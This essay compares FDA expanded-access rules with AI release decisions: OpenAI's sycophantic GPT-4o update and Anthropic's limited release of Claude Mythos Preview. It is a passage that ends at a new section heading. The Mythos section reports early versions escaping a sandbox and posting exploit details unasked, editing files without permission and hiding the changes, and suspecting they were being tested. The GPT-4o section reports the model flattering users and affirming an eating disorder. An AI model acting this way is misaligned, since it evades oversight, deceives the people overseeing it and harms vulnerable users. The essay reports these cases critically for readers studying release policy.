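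Treatment is usually limited to one course. During treatment, the doctor must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. Afterward, the doctor or the company must send the FDA a written summary of the results, including adverse effects. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA* explains that such reports can add to what doctors know about a drug, particularly when trials excluded similar patients.

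### Requests, refusals and known harms

The FDA allows nearly all single-patient requests. The totals below add up the annual counts in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* for drugs and biological products in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the latest years the agency has published.

| Tier | Requests received | Allowed to proceed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient | 18,429 | 18,267 | 99% |
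| Intermediate-size group | 237 | 210 | 89% |
| Widespread treatment | 113 | 103 | 91% |

About half of the single-patient requests came in fiscal year 2020, which included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 the FDA received 2,342 and allowed 2,314. The agency refused group requests more often, as one would expect if it applied the stricter standards, but it received few of them.

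The FDA decides these requests quickly. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately by telephone and processed the others in a median of four days. The FactCheck.org article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) quotes this testimony.

The review may improve safety even though the FDA approves 99 per cent of requests. Most weak requests probably never reach the agency, since a doctor must think the drug worth the risk and a company must agree to supply it. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told FactCheck.org that the agency also uses its confidential data to make companies change a treatment plan before approving it. The published figures do not count these changes, so they cannot show how much the review improves safety.

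The harms are harder to count. The FDA's annual figures cover requests and permissions, not what happened to the patients. Shulman, Kiwinda and colleagues wrote in *Retrospective evaluation of single patient investigational new drug (IND) requests* (2021) that the outcomes and toxicity of such treatment remained unknown in childhood cancer. The FDA reports that adverse events from expanded access have contributed to the safety information on a drug's label in very few cases, and it knows of none in which they prevented approval. This doesn't show that the treatment is safe, because doctors often cannot tell whether the drug or the disease did the damage. The patients are often sicker than those in trials, may be taking other drugs, and have no comparison group.

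### The Right to Try Act

Some campaigners thought that dying patients should not need the FDA's permission to take unapproved drugs. A federal appeals court had held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to these drugs, but the Goldwater Institute, a conservative policy group, says it helped to pass right-to-try laws in 41 states. A federal law, the *Right to Try Act of 2017*, followed in May 2018.

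The Act applies to patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. A doctor who is not paid by the manufacturer to do so must certify this, and the patient must consent in writing. The drug must have completed phase 1 and must either be in a trial meant to provide the main evidence of effectiveness or already be under review for approval. The Act is stricter here than the rules for single-patient expanded access, which do not require the drug to have reached any particular phase.

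If these conditions hold, neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to approve the treatment. Congress required written consent but exempted doctors from the FDA's regulations on what a consent form must contain. The doctor certifies that the patient qualifies but does not have to explain to any outside body why this drug is worth trying. Companies are protected from lawsuits over drugs they supply under the Act, and so are doctors unless they are grossly negligent or worse. The FDA may not use a bad outcome to delay a drug's approval unless a senior official determines that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. Companies must report each year how many patients they supplied, what the drugs were used for, and any serious adverse events they know of.

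Few companies have used the Act. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, but does not give the number of patients. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. In a survey of 238 community oncologists cited by FactCheck.org, 46 per cent had tried to use expanded access and 14 per cent had tried to use Right to Try.

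Critics argue that the Act removed a step that was not blocking anyone. Lurie said that companies refuse requests far more often than the FDA does, and the Act does not oblige them to supply a drug. Large companies also have reason to keep the agency involved, because they need its approval later. Johnson & Johnson requires FDA oversight, reasoning that the agency may have safety data nobody else has seen. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes such laws because they remove patient protections without improving access.

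Supporters can reply that if the FDA allows 99 per cent of requests, requiring its permission adds work and delay but rarely changes the outcome. Their main argument is about liberty, and the Senate described the Act as expanding "individual liberty and agency" for patients who knowingly accept a risk. The low uptake counts against the claim that the FDA was keeping large numbers of patients from treatment, but it does not refute the argument about liberty.

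Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the Act and now says it failed, though he credits the campaign with making expanded access better known and forcing the FDA to simplify its form. Single-patient requests rose from 1,911 in fiscal year 2019 to 2,342 in 2023, but the pandemic may also have made doctors more familiar with the process. The federal Act cannot have caused the FDA to simplify the form, because the agency issued guidance on the short version in June 2016. The state campaigns might have.

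The dispute has since moved to treatments designed for one person, which can hardly go through the trials that the Act requires. In June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs introduced a bill to create a way for patients with no approved options to get these treatments (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). The next month Riley (2026) argued in *We saved our daughter overseas* that no family should have to travel to another continent for a chance to save a child. Experts told KFF Health News that patients can already get such treatments through expanded access and that price is a greater obstacle than regulation.

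### What justifies the exception

A doctor who fills in Form 3926 writes a small version of Eddy's rationale. Her evidence may be limited, but she uses it only to argue that an uncertain drug is a reasonable choice for a patient with no good options. A company that wants to treat thousands of people makes a larger claim and has to support it with trials. In both cases the decision has to match the evidence, as Eddy wanted.

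Several features of the single case make the lower standard defensible:

- **Consent.** The person who takes the risk has agreed to it. This counts for less if the doctor describes the risk badly, as happened with some of the transplants.
- **No alternative.** The drug has to compare well with the untreated disease, not with a treatment that works. A risk that would be reckless for a patient with a good approved drug may be reasonable for someone who will otherwise die within months.
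- **Harm mostly confined to the patient.** If the drug is toxic, the patient suffers the side effects. Other people can still lose if patients stay out of trials. The FDA warns that even a series of single requests could slow the development of a drug for a rare disease, which is why it checks for interference every time.
- **A limited course under supervision.** A doctor watches the patient and can stop the drug, and the FDA can halt the treatment if it learns of a new danger.

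Consent has the strongest moral appeal of these, but neither Congress nor the FDA treats it as enough. A patient who has a satisfactory approved treatment does not qualify under either route, even if she is willing to take the risk.

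## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a broad release with misleading test results

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the personality of ChatGPT, a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. It needed nobody's permission, whereas a doctor who wants to give one patient an unapproved drug must explain her reasons to someone outside the hospital. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before launch, and nearly all the results were favourable. But the new version flattered people and encouraged harmful ideas, and the company withdrew it within days.

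OpenAI published two explanations of the update, a short one in April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It differs from the company's account on one important point.

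### Release and withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's response included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong or may come to harm. OpenAI admitted that the update had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

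Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for four to five days. OpenAI did not say how many people used the update, but the default model reached hundreds of millions.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

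### How thumbs-up ratings could teach a model to flatter

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the chatbot's memory and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

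A small change in how much each training signal counts can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented scores, that a candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.77 to 0.72. If they count for 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.76 to 0.71, and training then makes flattery more common.

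OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its staff blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how the effect could arise in theory. If the people who rate answers reward agreement with a false premise, training can teach a model to favor agreement in general.

Whether people reward agreement depends on who rates the answers and what they are rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users choose between two answers, they preferred the more agreeable one in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or a personal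 relationship. In another collection, designed to study diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. ChatGPT's buttons probably resemble Chatbot Arena more closely, because the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

Ratings are unlikely to be the whole cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. These models are small and do not include OpenAI's, but the result fits the history of GPT-4o, in which the ratings seem to have made an already sycophantic model worse. If so, OpenAI could not solve the problem just by removing the new ratings signal.

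### The evidence before launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful, which they compared in an A/B test. In such a test a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Staff called the winner HH. The evidence they had about it came from four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
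| Automated tests on fixed questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
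| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly" off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so one was feasible.

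The safety tests did not fill the gap, since they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get something dangerous out of the model. A sycophantic model can harm a user who only wants advice.

The sources disagree about how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but did not record it as a formal objection. By the newspaper's account, though, the people who made the decision had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

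OpenAI then asked whether it should hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. By framing the decision this way, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the testers, who had no figures to support their doubts. Launching also suited the company's commercial aims, because by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success.

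### User approval as a surrogate outcome

User approval is a surrogate outcome, like the tumour response that misled oncologists about bone marrow transplants. OpenAI wanted to know whether the update would serve people well, but it measured whether they liked the answers and came back. For many requests, people like the answers that serve them well. Someone whose code now runs will press thumbs-up, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is a worse guide when people ask for advice about their own conduct, because they may prefer an answer that leaves them worse off.

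In one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict they had had with either a sycophantic model or one adjusted to be less sycophantic. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. After a single conversation, the people who used it were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right than those who used the other model, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the sycophantic model 9 per cent higher in quality.

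An A/B test of those two models would have picked the one that worsened people's judgement. Approval is therefore a more misleading surrogate than tumour response. Long survival arguably required a tumour response, but a person can benefit from an answer she dislikes. The experiment recorded only what people intended straight after a chat, not whether they later apologised.

The A/B test was also too short to detect some harms. OpenAI admitted in April that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may enjoy a week of praise, quit her job because of it, and regret quitting months later.

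### What the testers' judgement was worth

OpenAI's testers had spent hours talking with the model, so they knew something about it that the figures didn't show. Their judgment rested on direct observation, like that of a doctor who has examined the patient, whereas the experts Eddy distrusted merely repeated accepted practice. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the testers' judgment.

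That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. People remember the testers' doubts because the launch went wrong, and OpenAI did not report how often its testers had doubted an update that turned out well. If they object to every second update, a company can learn little from one correct warning. OpenAI also couldn't tell from "slightly off" how many people the update might harm.

But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to check whether the testers were right. For example, it could have given the old and new versions a few hundred messages from users with foolish or dangerous plans and counted how often each version approved. A delay would have done little harm, because ChatGPT's users, unlike the women who sought transplants, already had something that worked and would have waited only a few weeks for a somewhat better version.

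### The decision under Eddy's rule

OpenAI identified a good deal of evidence but did not search for evidence against the launch, though it had reason to. In March, Altman and other executives had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to investigate.

The analysis was weaker than the search. OpenAI described its automated tests as a proxy for how useful a model is. Using them this way is reasonable if someone also asks where the proxy might fail. Nobody seems to have asked what, besides better answers, could make people prefer HH. The evidence justified concluding that the update was capable and that people liked it at first. It could have supported a longer trial with volunteers, but it did not justify making the update the default for hundreds of millions of people.

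OpenAI published no proper rationale when it released the update. It expected the change to be subtle, so it made little effort to explain it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. The two accounts are unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote them after the failure.

A written rationale would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. An honest one might have stated that HH scored well on maths, coding and safety, that users preferred it, and that a few testers disliked its tone. It would have been accurate but still reached the wrong conclusion, because none of this evidence measured sycophancy. Publishing it might have helped, because an outside reader who knew the research could have asked for the sycophancy results.

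OpenAI followed the measurements, overruled the experts and was wrong, which can look like an argument against Eddy's rule. A defender can answer that Eddy wanted evidence about the outcomes that matter, not just any measurements, and that OpenAI's process didn't meet that standard.

This defence is convincing, but it makes the rule harder to follow, because somebody has to judge which outcomes matter before anyone can measure them. New uses of a product can also create outcomes that nobody listed. OpenAI wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen people rely on ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice. However, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company launched the update without checking for it.

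### Sycophancy since the update

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception and personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to acting on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

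OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gave the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early measurements on real traffic found that sycophancy had fallen by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI was testing its own model, but it was at least measuring the behaviour that had caused the trouble. In October, the *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* reported that, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, responses that fell short of its aims in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65 to 80 per cent.

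OpenAI still had a commercial reason to favour a model like HH. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, that same October, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with people and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

Tests can still miss sycophancy that appears only in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often, on average, when a profile of the user came just before the question. A company that tests a model without such profiles will therefore underestimate how sycophantic it is with people whose details it remembers.

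Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for the harm that users and their families attribute to ChatGPT. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over mental health harms and suicides (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). One concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general also sued, citing sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court in December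 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

These suits are poor evidence about the April update. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released the update. A federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o that allegedly fed his delusions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI had withdrawn the update more than three months before the deaths. If the allegations are true, the greater harm came from versions that OpenAI did not recall.

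## Claude Mythos Preview: a model released only to selected organisations

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was better than any before it at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before criminals or hostile states had a similar model.

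On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages and a separate risk report. Its researchers also described the model's hacking skills in a technical post (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The company published much less about the organisations that received the model.

### The tests behind the decision

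Attackers get into computers by using vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about. An exploit is a method of attack that uses a vulnerability.

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of the model from 24 February. They found that, with very little human help, it could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for many of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, it combined several flaws to go from an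 ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

The model also did well in formal tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 hacking puzzles in one standard set. It solved each puzzle in all ten attempts, so the puzzles could no longer measure its limits. In a harder test, it had to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from a short description of each. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

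The most worrying test concerned the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found ways to make Firefox crash, but in several hundred attempts had turned them into working exploits only twice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of these crashes and five attempts at each, and the new model produced exploits very reliably. It nearly always used the same two bugs, but it still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed them and reran the test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the ability to develop exploits as a primary reason for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could combine individual steps into a complete attack.

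In outside testing, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No earlier model had finished it. But the model failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a step up over earlier models.

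Success in a test is only a proxy for real-world damage, and these tests could overstate or understate the danger. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, and no one was defending the simulated networks, so real attacks would be harder. But the outside testers limited how much text the model could process, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit. The zero-days are better evidence than any test score because they were real flaws in software people were using.

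### Rare failures with larger consequences

The system card describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, meaning the one that best behaves as its developers and users intend, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6, but it could do more damage when it did, and people supervised it less because they trusted it with longer tasks.

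In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. One early version edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions, and said it had seen no clear cover-ups by the final model.

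Anthropic acknowledged limits in its checks. A team spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment before staff could use the model widely, but missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later use. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic also found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

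Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk from the model acting harmfully on its own at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The analysis covers use inside Anthropic and leaves out dangers from outside use, because Anthropic judged that the limited release had reduced them enough. That may well be true, but it depends on how the partners used the model, and the report contains no evidence about this.

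### The published reasons

Anthropic justified withholding the model by arguing that the same skills help people repair software and attack it. It also argued that no company had safeguards that could reliably separate the two uses, and that other developers would soon have equally capable models. A limited release would therefore give defenders a head start while Anthropic worked on better safeguards.

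Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model from general release, according to a footnote in the system card. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold from which to predict whether Anthropic would make the same decision next time.

Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public does well on Eddy's four questions. Anthropic searched for evidence of danger, reported tests that the model failed, explained what the results meant and published its reasons on the day of the announcement. The evidence did not show how many attacks a general release would have caused. But strong evidence of a dangerous ability was enough to justify a delay, because customers could keep using Opus 4.6 and so lost little by waiting.

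### Who received the model, and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic described the other recipients only as more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

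In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

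These statements describe the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted. Neither announcement included a rule for deciding which organisations to admit, an explanation of how Anthropic had estimated the 100 million, or its reasons for choosing a particular partner over a similar organisation.

The US government also influenced who got access. In the spring, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later, Anthropic announced the larger expansion, which it said followed close collaboration with the government, but the public did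 not learn what had changed.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They could scan their own software and open-source code for flaws, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also urged partners not to let the model work unsupervised where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

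Anthropic used classifiers to watch for three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; risky work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and ordinary security work, such as looking for flaws. In a general release, it planned to block the first kind and much of the second. For Glasswing partners, it only monitored these requests, because it did not want to interrupt trusted defenders. Choosing which partners to trust thus took the place of blocking. Partners added in June also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

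### What the partners found

Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

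Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
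| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Independent security firms did most of the checking, so the finding that about nine in ten of the flaws were real is fairly strong evidence of the model's skill. The evidence that software had become safer was weaker, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the update. Many reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought it was unaware of some patches. But the maintainers, often volunteers, were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down.

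### The unauthorised users

A few members of a private Discord group reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They still had access two weeks later, though they had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

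According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report that someone had accessed the model through a contractor's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, reportedly did not have access to the model at the time.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That risk was real, but the reported breach involved one of Anthropic's contractors, not a partner, so stricter vetting of partners would not have prevented it. Anthropic also needed evidence about its own suppliers and who could reach the model through them.

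### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it started in February 2026 and began expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and argued that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026) noted that individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government document.

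OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses sample requests to illustrate the three levels of access that existed by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, but it would refuse to write an exploit for a published flaw. Verified defenders got a version that would write the exploit but would not run it against a live website. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would do both, to a smaller group who protect critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and account controls. The company had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

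Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners at its own discretion, so a company it left out could not tell whether it had failed a requirement, or which one. If a developer instead admits anyone who meets stated criteria, applicants know what to prove, and outsiders can check whether it treats similar applicants alike. Such criteria are a policy in Eddy's sense, even if each customer gets a different level of access, because they settle many decisions in advance. They therefore need evidence of their own. Proof of identity, for example, is weak evidence of what an applicant will do with an exploit.

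Discretion is still useful. In April, Anthropic could go straight to the maintainers of Linux and the largest browsers without first designing an application process, and saving a few weeks mattered if rival models were close. OpenAI also kept some discretion over GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered only as a limited preview.

### Criticisms of Project Glasswing

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the project might break US antitrust law. Google could secure its products before its competitors, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. She also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She wanted the partners to ask the Justice Department for its view of the arrangement, including what information they could share with one another.

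Anthropic can reply that repairs to Linux or Firefox protect everyone who uses them. The company gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). This is a good answer about public safety, but it does not help a small security firm compete with CrowdStrike.

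Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a direct competitor, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Singh recalled that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm OpenAI warned of never came. Anthropic did gain publicity, but AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs show that the model's abilities were real.

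The complaint that the restricted release left out defenders is harder to answer. Lindner warned that smaller companies might not keep up with AI-assisted attacks. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It planned to keep adding partners, but said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such abilities to everyone. Later that month, it released two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

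*After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised Anthropic's restraint but objected that it was voluntary. ARI wanted independent reviewers to examine such models before deployment, and developers to present their argument in a safety case. Independent review would also have helped with the choice of partners, which outsiders had little means of judging.

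### Evidence about a model and evidence about a recipient

Tests of a model can show what it is able to do and how often it misbehaves, but not whether a particular customer will use it properly or prevent others from using it. To judge that, a developer needs to know who will use the model, which systems they have permission to attack, how they protect their accounts and what they have done before. Anthropic could test Mythos Preview once for all its partners, but it had to examine each partner separately.

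Anthropic may have vetted its partners thoroughly. The system card refers to "carefully vetted partners", and a company has good reason not to publish a partner's weaknesses. Doctors who request unapproved drugs also keep their patients' histories private, but the FDA sees their reasons. In April, Anthropic could have published its security requirements and the number of people with access without exposing anyone.

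In October 2026 it went much further. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, with the evidence that applicants need for each:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
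| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and either a client reference or a redacted report. Both must confirm that they run background checks on staff and protect their logins against phishing. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

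Anthropic still has discretion over who gets access, since supplying the listed evidence does not guarantee approval. It also relies on organisations to vouch for some of their own security. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access without saying in its notice whether they had to supply the evidence it now asks of new applicants. Annual counts of applications, refusals and detected misuse would help outsiders judge whether the checks pick out safe users.

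## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as two products. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous work in hacking and biology, and gave its partners in Project Glasswing Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the story was told.

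### One model with two sets of safeguards

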